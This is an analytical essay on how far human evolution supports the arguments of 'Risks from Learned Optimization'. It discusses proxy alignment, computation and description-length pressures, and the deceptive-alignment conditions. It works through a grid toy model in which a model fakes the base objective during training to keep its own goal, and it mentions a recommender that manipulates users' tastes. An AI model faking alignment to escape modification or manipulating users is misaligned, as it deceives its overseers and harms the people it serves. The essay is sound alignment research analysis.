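In *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status*, Eli Tyre treats status as an example of evolution succeeding at alignment. Human brains reliably learn what high status is, and many people pursue it hard. This is good evidence that selection can instill a fairly abstract goal, but weaker evidence that it aligned humans with fitness, because someone who spends their thirties pursuing a prestigious career may have fewer children as a result.

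Proxies can also fail even when each one still leads to reproduction, because a new way to reproduce may satisfy none of them. Donating sperm involves no sex with a partner, and the donor usually doesn't spend time with the resulting children. dynomight mentions a Dutch man who donated so often that he may have 1,000 biological children. Alexander says he wants children, but he has no wish to donate to hundreds of sperm banks. A man whose goal was to spread his genes would be eager to donate, but most men ignore the opportunity, much as the red-seeking system passes a blue door.

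### Approximate and suboptimality alignment in people

A mesa-optimizer is *approximately aligned* if its objective is nearly the same function as the base objective and differs only because the system cannot represent the base objective exactly. Most human desires do not fit this description. Sexual pleasure, for example, is a different quantity from inclusive fitness, although the two used to rise together.

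The wish for many descendants comes closer to what "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls approximate alignment. A man who wants as large a family line as possible but counts only his sons' children is pursuing a faulty version of something near fitness, since a daughter's child shares as much of his genome as a son's child does, about a quarter on average. He is still an awkward example, because his error comes from custom, whereas the paper means errors that arise from representing the objective inside the system. Anyone who did try to maximize inclusive fitness would soon run into limits of that kind, because nobody can keep track of how closely they are related to everyone they affect and how many children each of those people has as a result.

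A *suboptimality-aligned* system has the wrong objective but scores well because of a defect or limitation in its reasoning. In the paper's example, a robot's objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It cleans the room because it wrongly believes this destroys the dirt, and it will stop when it learns that it doesn't. A human parallel would be a couple who have no interest in children but raise several because they believe only their descendants' offerings can make them comfortable after death. If the belief is false, the couple reproduce because of a mistake, and they may stop if they discover it.

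The limitation can also be ignorance. "Risks from Learned Optimization" describes a system that could reach its objective by a simple strategy or a complicated one. Only the simple strategy serves the base objective, and at first it is the only one the system knows. Reliable contraception is a complicated strategy, and people who wanted sex without children took a very long time to find it. This history is therefore a case of side-effect alignment in terms of what people wanted, and of suboptimality alignment in terms of what they knew. dynomight attributes much of the gap between what people do and what would maximize their fitness to intelligence, because people who can think and plan find ways to satisfy a drive without its original consequences. On this view, a mesa-optimizer can become less aligned by becoming more capable, even if its goals don't change.

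### Why people do not feign concern for fitness

In *deceptive alignment*, a mesa-optimizer has learned what the base objective is and that training will modify the mesa-optimizer if it scores badly. It therefore pursues the base objective for the time being to protect its own. "Risks from Learned Optimization" classifies this as a form of instrumental alignment, since doing well on the base objective helps the mesa-optimizer achieve its own objective.

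The paper's example is a system that moves around a small grid for five rounds. The base objective is to reach corner A, and the mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many rounds as possible. Training covers only the first two rounds. If the system goes to B in the first round, training changes its objective and it goes to A from then on, so it reaches B only once. If it goes to A in both training rounds, it keeps its objective and can reach B in the remaining three rounds.

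Hubinger and colleagues give three conditions for deceptive alignment:

1. The mesa-optimizer's objective extends across parameter updates, so that it cares about what happens after training has changed the system.
2. It can model the fact that a process is selecting it for a base objective, and it has some idea of what that objective is.
3. It expects the threat of modification to go away eventually.

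People now meet the condition about knowledge, because they learned of evolution from evidence around them. The paper cites this as a plausible way for a machine to discover its own situation. For almost all of human evolution, though, nobody knew it was happening, so nobody could have pretended to care about fitness.

The condition about the threat of modification fails in its ordinary form, because natural selection cannot change what a living person wants. Alexander says that evolution "got one chance" to set his values, when it created him. A footnote in the paper allows for a different threat, that the base optimizer never selects the mesa-optimizer. The condition then holds trivially, since this threat ends as soon as the mesa-optimizer exists. Living people no longer face it, so they have nothing to gain by pretending.

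Selection does modify lineages, so a person who cared about the desires of their distant descendants might have a reason to act as if they valued fitness. Imagine a woman who loves solitude, believes the taste is heritable, and wants people to have it in a thousand years. She would rather have no children, but she has eight so that the genes behind the taste don't disappear. She also expects technology to one day free her descendants from selection, so that they can live alone as they please. This would come close to deceptive alignment, since selection could not distinguish her from a woman who simply wanted eight children. Professing a concern for fitness would not help, because selection depends only on actual descendants.

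Hardly anyone has such a plan. People who want their values to last usually teach them or write them down, which works faster than breeding. So the condition about long-range objectives also fails for nearly everyone.

People do deceive when somebody can dismiss or retrain them, as when a new employee hides an opinion until the probation period ends. Gradient descent repeatedly modifies the same network, so a network that understood its training would face a threat of modification that evolution does not pose to a living person. People's openness toward evolution is therefore poor evidence about how a machine would behave.

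### Falling birth rates and a growing population

Birth rates and population size seem to support opposite conclusions about whether humans are misaligned with fitness. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts global fertility at 2.3 births per woman, down from 3.3 in 1990. A population needs about 2.1 to maintain its size in the long run without migration. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?*, using United Nations figures for 2024, reports that 131 of 237 countries and areas, with 68% of the world's people, were below that level.

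Some places have fertility rates far below replacement level. Eurostat's *Record-low fertility, with differences across EU regions* (2026) gives a rate of 1.34 for the European Union in 2024, the lowest since the series began in 2001. Japan's rate fell to 1.14 in 2025, according to health ministry data in Xinhua's *Japan births, fertility rate hit record lows in 2025*. At these rates and without migration, each generation would be about 36% smaller than the last in the European Union and 46% smaller in Japan.

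The human population is meanwhile larger than ever, at about 8.3 billion according to a United Nations estimate reported in dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst* (2026). In 2024, the United Nations projected that it would peak at around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. The economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick instead expect a peak of 9 billion in 2056. They also think global fertility may fall below replacement in 2026, as the Chinese outlet Red Star News reported in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平* (2026).

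A population can keep growing for decades despite low fertility because past growth has left many people of childbearing age. The United Nations attributes 79% of the population increase it expects through 2054 to this youthful age structure.

As with the hawks and doves, neither trend measures alignment. A gene that every human carries has a frequency of 100% whether there are eight million humans or eight billion. Low fertility may not reflect people's goals. According to Gulf News' *Global fertility crisis*, Natalia Kanem argued as head of the United Nations Population Fund that people lack meaningful choices rather than the desire for children. People who want more children than they can have are more like a maze system that is looking for the door and cannot find it than one that is looking for something else.

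But the two explanations are hard to separate. A couple who would have a third child if housing were cheaper are weighing that child against space and money. If spreading their genes were their overriding goal, they would put up with the crowding. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* makes the modest claim that people regularly trade off inclusive genetic fitness against other values, which covers such cases.

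### The case that people are fairly well aligned

Jacob Cannell argues in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* that humans are an enormous success by evolution's measure, which he takes to be something like the number of copies of the genes that define humans. Human genes have not suffered anything like the total failure that people fear from AI, in which humanity goes extinct and the score is zero.

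Cannell's opponent in the dialogue *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* replies that most individuals are far from single-minded about promoting their own genes. They disagree about whose alignment is in question. Cannell considers humanity as a whole and treats it as one of the patterns that evolution in general might produce in large numbers. The opponent answers that the vast majority of the optimization that designed humans came from evolution among humans.

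The opponent seems right for the 2019 paper's purposes, because that selection depended on how well one person's genes did relative to another's. Cannell's measure instead shows whether a mismatch in goals has led to disaster by the base optimizer's standard. It has not so far, but new technology could change that. For example, if people moved their minds onto computers and gave up their bodies, they might flourish while human DNA disappeared.

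*The Evolution Argument Sucks* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer peralice, makes a newer version of the argument, based on what people want. It starts from the view that selection spreads traits rather than molecules. Peralice argues that most people intrinsically want a future with many people who resemble them in body and behavior, and therefore want their genes to spread, even if they never think about genes and don't want to maximize anything. In the 2019 paper's terms, this would shift the classification of people from proxy alignment toward approximate alignment.

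The argument does not justify its step from people in general to one's own descendants. Nearly all humans resemble one another in body and behavior, so a neighbor's children can satisfy the wish for a human future as well as one's own can. But selection favors a person's genetic variants only if that person or their relatives leave more descendants than others do. The argument is stronger for the many people who want children who take after them in particular, but they usually want two or three, and few show any interest in having hundreds through donation.

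peralice also doubts that a stronger urge to reproduce would have produced more people. The drives that seem misaligned led humans to build an industrial civilization, and the population exploded. A reader objected that nobody could define or measure that counterfactual. peralice replied that evolution could obviously have made people more obsessed with babies and did not, so such an obsession must have had costs, perhaps by leaving less time for maintaining a community. This is plausible for small bands of foragers. Industry cannot explain why the drive has its present strength, though, because it arrived only a few centuries ago, after selection had largely shaped human desires.

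Some of the shortfall may have nothing to do with people's goals, as peralice also argues. Few people who spend hours watching short videos would say that this serves any goal they have. If such habits leave people with fewer children than they want, they are pursuing their goals badly. That possibility makes birth rates weaker evidence of what people value, but it does not explain why people who plan their families carefully still plan small ones.

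dynomight tried to put numbers on the question by scoring how strongly modern people still pursue seven goals that plausibly helped their ancestors reproduce. Status got 10 out of 10, physical needs 9.5, parenting 7 and friendship and family ties 6. The average was 8.2. dynomight admits to having made the numbers up, and draws two conflicting conclusions from them. One is that evolution did well, since people could have invented birth control and stopped having babies altogether. The other is that it failed when it broke fitness down into these goals, because none of them leads people to donate sperm or eggs, which is now by far the most effective way to reproduce. Culture complicates the first conclusion, because many people want children partly because their parents raised them to, and an AI may have no equivalent influence keeping it on track.

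The reader who objected to peralice's point about industry judged that humans produce babies at a rate "way better than chance but way worse than the optimum". This reader thought it was a matter of interpretation whether to call that aligned, but that an AI with a similar relationship to its training signal would probably count as misaligned. The 2019 definitions support that judgment because they require robust agreement between the two objectives, which differ in the cases of contraception and sperm donation. But the definitions don't measure how much the objectives differ, so the same person can be described as both "pseudo-aligned" and "fairly well aligned".

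## Why evolution gave humans proxies instead of the goal of fitness

Section 3.2 of "Risks from Learned Optimization" gives two reasons why natural selection would favor people who want proxies such as food, company and comfort for their own sake, rather than only as means to spreading their genes. A goal of fitness would take a lot of computation to pursue and a long description to specify.

### The stubbed toe

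A person who cared only about spreading their genes would have to infer that eating, cooperating with others and avoiding injury help to do that. The paper's extreme example is a child who stubs a toe. A real child feels pain and takes more care next time, but a child who cared only about genes would have to realize that stubbing a toe slightly lowers the chance of reproducing twenty years later. Hubinger explained on the AXRP podcast that toes help a person run, which helps with finding food and attracting a mate.

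The paper calls the alternative pre-computation. Individuals who disliked injury left more descendants, so the dislike spread. Children now inherit it without having to work out that injury reduces their fitness, and can use their brains to avoid getting hurt. In the paper's terms, the mesa-optimizer only has to pursue proxies that the base optimizer has already found to serve the base objective, which makes it proxy-aligned.

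An invented example shows the tradeoff. Suppose an agent has 100 units of computation for each decision, and its score is the correlation between its goal and fitness, multiplied by the square root of the units left for planning. An agent whose goal is fitness has a correlation of 1 but uses 60 units to infer what serves fitness, leaving 40 for planning and a score of √40, or about 6.3. An agent with a proxy goal can use all 100 units for planning, so its score is 10 times the proxy's correlation with fitness. The agent with the proxy scores higher if that correlation exceeds about 0.63.

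The harder the inference is, the worse a proxy can be and still win:

| Units spent inferring what serves fitness | Score of the agent that wants fitness | Correlation a proxy must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 60 | 6.3 | 0.63 |
| 96 | 2 | 0.2 |

Hubinger and colleagues expect complex environments to favor proxies for this reason, and also because such environments contain more possible proxies. But a proxy works well only if its correlation with fitness stays fairly stable. Suppose the correlation is 0.9 while selection is shaping the brain, so selection favors the proxy, and contraception later reduces the correlation to 0.3. The proxy agent's score then falls from 9 to 3, while the agent that wants fitness would still score 6.3.

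The threshold also depends on how much computation is available. If agents had 10,000 units for each decision and the inference still took 60, an agent that wanted fitness would lose almost nothing, and a proxy would need a correlation above 0.997 to beat it.

### Mistakes about what serves fitness

The paper adds that a brain might infer the wrong things, and economists had already studied this problem. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, model an agent that can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food that is risky to reach. Success means surviving long enough to reproduce, and the agent values it at 1. The agent also gets a value of y from eating itself. It eats if

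y + δ > 0

where δ is its own estimate of how much eating would raise its chance of success. If the agent processed its information perfectly, the best y would be zero, and it should want only success. Otherwise, some other value of y almost always does better.

Suppose that eating would raise the agent's chance of success by 5 percentage points, but the agent has not seen a famine for years and wrongly estimates that the risk of fetching the food outweighs the benefit by 2 points. It goes hungry if y, its liking for food, is zero, but it eats if y is 0.04, because 0.04 − 0.02 is positive. The same liking will sometimes mislead it. For example, if eating would lower its chances by 3 points and it knows this, it still eats, because 0.04 − 0.03 is also positive. Selection favors the value of y that gives the best results overall.

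Better beliefs would also solve the problem, but Samuelson and Swinkels argue that they are much harder to evolve than better tastes. If some people like carrots a little more than others do, selection can favor whichever taste works best, however complicated the reasons. An inborn understanding of what vitamin A does in the body would take far more trial and error to produce. People can't learn this for themselves either, because nobody could find out quickly enough which nutrients lead to healthy births.

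Rayo and Robson (2012), in *Biology and the Arguments of Utility*, describe a division of knowledge between evolution and the individual. Evolution has established over a long history that food is good for fitness, while the individual can see where the food is today. An inherited liking for food lets the individual act on both. Similarly, nobody is born knowing that a mate with a compatible immune system is better for their children's health, but such mates seem to smell good.

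These models explain why people value things besides offspring, but not why they would not value fitness itself. The agent in Samuelson and Swinkels's model still values success. Rayo and Robson's simplest optimal utility function is the number of offspring plus a term that depends on the agent's actions. Many people want children, which fits this pattern to some extent, but few of them judge every meal and every risk by its effect on the number of children they expect to have.

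### A goal with nothing to do

In their interview, Filan suggested to Hubinger a similar combination. Evolution could have given Filan the goal of spreading his genes together with some ready-made advice, such as that stubbing a toe doesn't help and that pain is typically bad. He would behave sensibly from the start, and if the advice stopped serving the goal, he might eventually notice. This is a gap in the pre-computation argument, because a person with such advice would not have to infer everything from scratch.

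Filan saw two problems with having both the goal and the advice. First, together they require a longer description than the advice alone. Second, as long as he is not clever enough to see where they diverge, he acts on the advice and the goal has no influence on his behavior, so the goal might drift at random or disappear. Hubinger agreed with both points.

The second problem is that selection acts on goals only through behavior. If an extra wish to spread their genes changes nothing about people's behavior, selection won't remove mutations that damage that wish. The goal would last only if it improved behavior often enough, perhaps by leading people to give up a desire that had stopped producing children. Early humans would rarely have understood their situation well enough to do this. In the economists' models, by contrast, the value placed on offspring affects every close decision, so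 selection would maintain it.

### How long a description fitness needs

The paper's argument about description length would apply even to a brain with unlimited time to think. Many objectives agree with the base objective in training but not elsewhere, and some of them are likely to be simpler than the base objective. A base optimizer that favors short descriptions will therefore tend to find one of these simpler objectives.

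Hubinger and colleagues think the difference was especially large for humans. Pain and the taste of food relate directly to the senses, so a genome can specify a desire about them briefly. But early humans could not observe DNA or infer from what they saw how their actions affected their genetic fitness. To have fitness as a goal, they would have needed an inborn model of DNA and of the many things that influence fitness, and all of it would have had to fit in the genome.

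The essay *Human values and biases are inaccessible to the genome* describes a further obstacle. A genome can connect a circuit to nerve cells in the eye, because their location is predictable. But each brain has to learn the idea of death and may store it in a different place, so the genome probably can't connect a circuit to it. People who are blind from birth, for example, develop very different functional areas in the brain, so a circuit connected to the place where sighted people store the idea of a person would miss it in a blind person's brain. By this reasoning, learning about genes would not have made early humans value them, because no inherited circuit could have attached a desire to the new idea.

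The essay gives only a 3% chance that the genome has direct access to several mental events of this kind. Some commenters thought this underestimated evolution. One pointed out that organisms regulated their internal states long before they had complex brains, so a genome can define goals such as not being hungry through bodily signals. Another cited imprinting, in which a simple inborn detector picks out roughly the right thing early in life and a learned concept gradually takes over. These mechanisms might explain a desire for food or an attachment to a parent, but they seem unlikely to produce a desire for more copies of one's alleles, because neither bodily signals nor a simple detector can register those copies.

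But a person could want something close to fitness without any idea of DNA. Early humans could see their children and grandchildren, and could have wanted as many as possible. The commenter TurnTrout, responding to *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, notes that humans' evolutionary history fits a goal of passing on one's pattern in some other form just as well as a goal about genomes. The description-length argument therefore works well against a goal of allele frequency but less well against a wish for many descendants. The computation argument works against both, since a child who cared only about having grandchildren would still have to work out how a stubbed toe affects reproduction.

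### What carries over to trained models

Hubinger and colleagues say that evolution "seems to differ from machine learning" in how long a description the base objective needs. Early humans had no information about fitness, but a model trained on text can read about its own objective. In Hubinger's example, programmers train a model to optimize for human values, and the model reads the Wikipedia page on ethics. The model can learn about human values as it learns about anything else, and its goal can refer to what it has learned instead of containing a full account of those values.

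Gradient descent can also make that connection more easily than a genome can, because it keeps adjusting the network's weights after the network has formed a concept, whereas a person's genome is fixed at conception.

The description-length argument is therefore much weaker for models trained on text than for early humans. It still applies to some extent because the base objective is whatever score the training process uses, and a model can be trained on many texts about ethics without learning how a particular set of human raters will judge its answers.

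The computation argument carries over better. Even a model that represents its objective correctly has to work out which actions serve it, and a ready-made preference can save that computation. A coding model with a preference for short functions does not have to infer, in each case, whether a short function will please the user. "Risks from Learned Optimization" concludes that penalizing a model's running time is a "double-edged sword", because the penalty makes mesa-optimizers less likely to arise but makes any that do arise more likely to pursue proxies.

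AI safety researcher Rohin Shah suggested that whatever pushes training toward heuristics and proxies generally makes mesa-optimizers less likely, but makes those that arise more likely to be pseudo-aligned. He was commenting on *The Inner Alignment Problem* (evhub, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), the forum version of this part of the paper. Hubinger agreed that this was a good general takeaway, with exceptions. For example, building a search procedure into a system by hand seems to help with both problems.

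More computation may reduce the advantage of proxies, as it did in the invented example when the budget rose to 10,000 units. A model that reasons at length before answering can spend some of that computation working out what its objective requires. But a harder task may make this harder to work out, so a larger budget does not guarantee that proxies lose their advantage.

### Knowing an objective without adopting it

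A model that can read about the base objective may still not pursue it for its own sake. Hubinger and colleagues distinguish internalizing the base objective from modeling it, and credit the distinction to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. In internalization, training changes the mesa-objective until it matches the base objective. In modeling, the system learns the base objective as a fact about the world, but its own objective may stay the same.

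People who learn about evolution model its objective without internalizing it. *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* describes an offer to kill a person and use their atoms to build something that spreads their genes as effectively as possible. Anyone whose goal was fitness should consider this about the best offer they could get. Most people would be horrified, including those who understand exactly what inclusive fitness is.

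A machine that has a model of the base objective might come to act on that objective in two ways. Training may change the machine's goal to point to what it has learned, which the paper calls *corrigible alignment*. Or the machine may keep its old goal and serve the base objective only to avoid modification, which is *deceptive alignment*.

Hubinger explained the three possibilities on the AXRP podcast with an analogy from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris, in which God selects people by how closely they follow the Bible. Jesus represents internalization because he already has the same goals as God. Martin Luther represents corrigible alignment because he wants to do whatever the Bible says and studies it to find out. Blaise Pascal represents deception because he doesn't care about the Bible but follows it, knowing that God is selecting people. Hubinger argued that there are many more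 possible Pascals than Luthers, because people with almost any goal could have Pascal's reason to conform, while a Luther must care about the Bible in particular.

This count is weak evidence about what training will produce, because training does not choose at random among possible systems. Hubinger himself called it "a very naive prior" and went on to consider other factors, such as simplicity. According to the paper, pressure for speed favors internalization, because a deceptive system has to spend computation looking for chances to pursue its own goal. Pressure for short descriptions instead favors corrigible or deceptive alignment, because both kinds of system can look up details of the base objective rather than store them. Text that describes the base objective therefore makes it easier for a model to have the right goal, but also to fake having it.

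The human case is weak evidence of which outcome is likely, because natural selection, unlike gradient descent, cannot change the goals of someone who has learned about it. According to the paper, much depends on whether training corrects the mesa-objective before the system understands enough to protect it. Current methods change a system only slightly after each mistake, and a system that could remember earlier episodes might learn about its objective faster than training could correct it.

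If the system learns fast enough and then cooperates fully with training, its own goal has almost no effect on its outputs. Filan thought that an innate goal of fitness might then disappear, because selection would not preserve it. Hubinger and colleagues expect a deceptive system's goal to stay mostly the same, because training puts little pressure on it to change. They allow that random drift, or pressure toward simpler or faster systems, might still alter the goal.

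## How much the paper's case depends on the example, and what its authors later said

Evolution comes up in nine places in the 2019 paper, counting two footnotes, but not in the abstract or the conclusion.

| Place | What the paper says | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Introduction, footnote | The term "optimization daemon" came out of discussions about humans and evolution | To explain a change of vocabulary |
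| Section 1.1 | Evolution produced brains whose objective differs from its own | To illustrate the terms outside machine learning |
| Section 1.1, footnote | The analogy will probably not survive intense scrutiny | To warn the reader |
| Section 2.1 | Human survival on the savanna seemed to benefit from search | To contrast with tic-tac-toe |
| Section 2.1 | Plants follow simple rules, while animals optimize for themselves | To illustrate the toy model |
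| Section 2.2 | DNA determines the structure of the brain only indirectly | To point out a difference from deep learning |
| Section 3.2 | People want food, community and mates, not the spread of their genes | To illustrate pre-computation |
| Section 3.2 | Early humans could not learn about DNA from their senses | To point out a difference from machine learning |
| Section 4.2 | Humans found out that evolution had produced them | To suggest that a machine could find out about its training |

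Hubinger and colleagues usually make a general point before turning to biology, often with a hedge such as "may illustrate" or "seems". In the two passages about DNA, they contrast machine learning with evolution. They come closest to using the human case as evidence in section 4.2, where they argue that since people deduced their own situation, a machine could too.

Hubinger and colleagues objected in a footnote to the anthropomorphic connotations of the older term "daemon", which is odd given that their main example from outside machine learning is humans and evolution.

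One way to find out how much the paper depends on evolution is to delete all nine passages and see which arguments still work.

### The definitions and the case for search

"Risks from Learned Optimization" does not rely on evolution to define its terms. Its introduction explains both levels of optimization with a neural network that plans, and the maze with red doors shows how a mesa-objective can differ from the base objective. But the red-door network is hypothetical, and TreeQN searches only because its designers built the search in. Humans are the paper's only real case of an optimizer that arose unplanned and had the wrong goal.

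"Risks from Learned Optimization" discusses the nearest machine candidates for mesa-optimizers, such as RL², in its section on related work. Wang and colleagues argued that their network must be running its own learning procedure, because it could adapt to very different problems without further training. Hubinger and colleagues present this conclusion only as that team's claim.

The argument that varied tasks favor search also doesn't depend on the evolution example. Its toy model has no biological quantities, and chess, Go and Shogi can illustrate it as well as plants and animals. In 2019 the best programs for these games combined learned heuristics with a hand-written tree search, because fixed responses did not scale to so many positions. "Risks from Learned Optimization" infers that a network trained to play chess well without a built-in search would plausibly have to learn something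 like one.

Filan and Hubinger debated this part of the case on AXRP without using biology. Filan suggested that programmers might avoid mesa-optimizers by training many narrow systems, each with too little computing time to search, and picking the right one for each job. Eric Drexler had proposed a similar division of labor called "comprehensive AI services". Hubinger replied that the world is so varied that even if its problems were split among 10,000 systems, each system would still face enough variety to need search. His reply is a guess about how much the problems have in common, and human evolution is not a way to check it.

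The argument from compression doesn't depend on the evolution example either. Hubinger compared an optimizer with a lookup table that behaves identically. The table is fast because it only has to find the right entry, but it is enormous because it stores an entry for every situation. The optimizer is slower but much smaller. A training process will therefore select the optimizer if it favors short descriptions and the table if it favors speed.

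One argument that trained systems may learn to search uses humans as an example but does not depend on how they evolved. People often act as optimizers, so a system that predicts people well may have to reason about optimization, and it could reuse the same machinery for its own optimization. Hubinger applied this argument to language models. A person writing a sentence looks for the best word, and a model that predicts the sentence might do well by generating several continuations and comparing them. He thought search was less likely in language models than in systems trained by reinforcement learning, though not unlikely. The argument would be much weaker if people did not search.

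### The case for wrong goals

The example of the lamp and the button is enough to show unidentifiability, the problem that training may be unable to distinguish one objective from another. Every wrong objective that does equally well in training is another way for a system to be pseudo-aligned, so wrong objectives will usually outnumber the right one.

Hubinger and colleagues also argue from the order in which a system learns. Gradient descent adjusts each part of a network given the current state of the other parts, so it tends to develop an ability only when that ability helps immediately. For example, a robot that can clean floors only by collecting dust has to learn how its movements affect the dust. To aim at clean floors for their own sake, it would also have to learn how collecting dust affects the floor, but that knowledge is of little use until it can collect dust. Hubinger and colleagues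 therefore expect such a system to become good at pursuing proxies first and perhaps robustly aligned later. They call the argument informal, and it depends on the system's abilities being neatly separable.

They also doubt that programmers could easily train the wrong objectives away. In adversarial training, programmers look for situations in which a wrong objective would lead to bad behavior, and train the system on them. If training finds objectives with short descriptions more easily, the programmers have to rule out every wrong objective with a shorter description than the right one. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible descriptions, so there are about 1,000 shorter than 10 bits and about a million shorter than 20. This count probably overstates the difficulty, because one test can rule out many objectives at once. For example, a maze with a blue door and a red chair counts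 against every objective of reaching something red.

The pre-computation argument depends more on the human example. According to this argument, ready-made proxies save a system the work of inferring what serves the base objective. The claim is plausible without humans, but they are the paper's only concrete case of it.

Simulations that Singh, Lewis and Barto published ten years earlier could have partly filled this gap. But the extra penalty for thirst seems to have helped their agents learn, whereas the 2019 argument is about the computation each decision takes.

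Even with humans included, the evidence for pre-computation is hard to interpret, because the limits of the genome may also explain why people want proxies for genetic fitness. If those limits explain most of what people want, humans are poor evidence of a pressure that also acts on machines. Nobody can test this by comparing humans with a species that evolved in the same way but whose genome could hold more information.

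### The case for deception

The argument about deceptive alignment depends least on the evolution example. If the remark about how humans discovered their origins were removed, section 4.2 would still have the example of a program that forecasts technology stocks. Its programmers might give it data about current AI to improve its forecasts, and it could use the same data to learn about its own situation.

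The paper's main illustration, the small grid with corners A and B, is simple enough to calculate. A visit to B in either of the two training rounds costs the system all its later visits. Suppose it cannot tell which of the five rounds it is in, so that the best it can do is go to B with some fixed probability p each time. Its expected number of visits to B is

p + (1 − p)p + (1 − p)² × 3p

The terms cover a visit to B in the first round, a first visit in the second round, and the visits after training if the system has avoided B in both rounds. The total reaches its maximum of about 1.13 visits when p is 5/9, or about 0.56. Always going to B gives one visit, and never going gives none. The paper puts the best probability at about 0.61, a difference that hardly changes the result. A system that cannot detect the end of training may therefore still have a reason to avoid B some of the time.

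A deceptive system must have a goal concerning what happens after training next modifies it. This is the weakest step in the argument, and it doesn't depend on evolution either. Filan told Hubinger on AXRP that he found this the most implausible part, because gradient descent modifies a system without any information about whether such a goal will succeed later.

Hubinger answered with the example of a system that has learned to look for red things in one episode, or run, of its task. If it discovers that later episodes also contain red things, it will probably pursue those too, because training gave it no reason to distinguish between episodes. He called this argument "very hand-wavy" and the question a big open one. He also mentioned training methods that directly favor goals that extend beyond one episode, by keeping the models that score best over many episodes. A video recommender trained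 this way could score higher by changing its users' tastes to ones that are easier to satisfy later.

Hubinger guessed that most of the existential risk from AI comes from inner alignment failures, mainly deceptive ones, though he said he had no clear analysis behind any number. Deceptive alignment, the failure that worried him most, is also the part of the paper's case that depends least on the evolution example.

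### What kind of proof the example is

In a footnote in section 1.1, "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls the example "an evocative analogy (and, to some extent, an existence proof)". It says the example is meant to make the main ideas clear and that more careful arguments come later.

Every relevant difference between evolution and gradient descent weakens an analogy between them, but an existence proof doesn't depend on their resemblance. An ostrich proves that birds don't have to fly, however little it looks like a sparrow, as long as it is a bird. Similarly, humans prove that an optimizer can produce another optimizer with a different objective, as long as natural selection and humans both count as optimizers.

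This may be why Hubinger and colleagues added "to some extent". Natural selection is not an optimizer by their strict definition, because nothing in nature explicitly represents fitness. Humans may not be either, since it is unclear whether a person's brain stores a single objective. Both qualify under a looser definition that requires only a process that reliably selects by results and a creature that plans toward its own ends.

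Even as a loose proof, the human example refutes the belief that selecting hard enough for something must produce a mind that wants it. It is compatible with the weaker belief that careful training usually produces the right goal, because it does not show how often selection produces a mind with a different goal, or whether gradient descent ever does.

One case is weak evidence of how often powerful optimization processes produce minds with the wrong goals. Suppose someone considers every share from 0 to 100% equally likely, which makes their estimate 50%. If they examine one process at random and find that it produced such a mind, Laplace's rule of succession raises the estimate to (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or about 67%.

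In the example's favor, people chose evolution because it produced us, not because it had produced a gap. If humans had turned out to care only about fitness, optimists would now be citing the same example. But the calculation treats evolution as a random draw from a group that includes the training of neural networks. That is hard to defend because the two differ in many ways, so even this modest increase is probably too large.

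In its conclusion, the paper calls the work "still only speculative". It says that mesa-optimizers may be very unlikely in advanced systems, in which case inner alignment would not be a concern, or may be both likely and difficult to prevent. The human example is compatible with either possibility.

The caveat in the footnote on evolution appears to be older than the paper's revisions, so it does not seem to be a later concession to critics. Two texts of the paper are dated 11 June 2019, six days after the preprint first went up. One introduces the definition of the behavioral objective with the words "more formally". A reader of the forum series objected that this phrase made the definition sound more precise than it was, and Hubinger and colleagues left it out of the other text, which is therefore probably the later one. The footnote has the same wording in both texts, and only its number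 changes, from 8 to 9. The forum version also has a note at the same point. Because the later text kept the June date, the date alone does not prove that the first version included the footnote.

### Hubinger's remarks in 2021

When Filan asked on AXRP in February 2021 whether someone like himself was a mesa-optimizer, Hubinger warned that it is easy "to go astray" by thinking too much about humans and evolution and forgetting that humans are not machine learning models. He called humans "relatively non-central" and said they were not the example he would put first. He still found them useful to think about, because evolution was the only training process known to have produced a highly intelligent system.

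Hubinger came back to the example later in the interview, when Filan asked whether richer training data should make people less worried about inner alignment, since it would contain more cases where right and wrong objectives lead to different behavior. Hubinger replied that programmers often stop training well before a network fits all its data, so training may favor a simpler network with a simpler goal, even though another goal would fit the data better. He said of humans and evolution, "I don't necessarily love this example," but added that it was in some sense the only one available, and then told the story of the stubbed toe.

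So just after expressing doubts about the example, Hubinger relied on it for a claim about machines. The claim matters in practice because it implies that more varied data may not be enough to give a system the right goal. Humans fit the pattern, since ancestral life included cases where a proxy and fitness diverged, such as sex during pregnancy, and selection kept the proxy anyway. But early humans had no way to represent genetic fitness, so it is hard to generalize from them.

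Filan also asked Hubinger how confident he was in the paper's arguments. Hubinger was pretty confident that search would be a component of models and that training would produce simple, fast proxies. He was unsure whether a model would have one really coherent objective, and less sure about deception, partly because there were no examples of it.

This ranking matches the human case closely. People search, and they want things simpler than fitness, but they do not seem to have a single coherent objective and they do not deceive evolution. The match may be a coincidence. Hubinger said the paper's arguments rest on what researchers know about the inductive biases of machine learning, and cited work by his co-author Joar Skalse on which functions a neural network tends to compute before training. Some of Skalse's theoretical results connect this tendency to the length of a function's shortest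 description. Still, the example may have had more influence on how plausible the arguments seem than its nine brief appearances suggest.

### Trained models as examples

Hubinger kept the example partly because evolution was the only training process known to produce high intelligence. That reason no longer applies, because gradient descent has since produced ChatGPT and then much more capable systems. But a capable model could replace humans as an example of misaligned mesa-optimization only if it searched internally for options that suit an objective, and if that objective differed from the one that training rewarded.

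The Sokoban network that Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues studied in 2025 largely meets the condition about search, because it plans its moves without having been given a planning routine. In 2019, Hubinger and colleagues could only imagine a similar algorithm being learned. However, the network's plans connect boxes to target squares, as the puzzle requires, so it shows learned search but no evident difference between its goal and the one it was trained on.

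Chess is a less clear case than the 2019 paper suggested. The network studied in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* looks ahead, but it doesn't base all its moves on that lookahead, so it is harder to say what objective the whole network is pursuing.

Hubinger said in 2021 that trained models sometimes pursued proxies, but that many behaved badly in unfamiliar situations without pursuing anything coherently. A network that keeps bumping into walls on its way to the green arrow is not much like a person who plans a childless life and enjoys it. The more capable a model is in new situations, the less plausible it is that its failures come from incompetence, and the more useful it is as a test of whether its goal has carried over.

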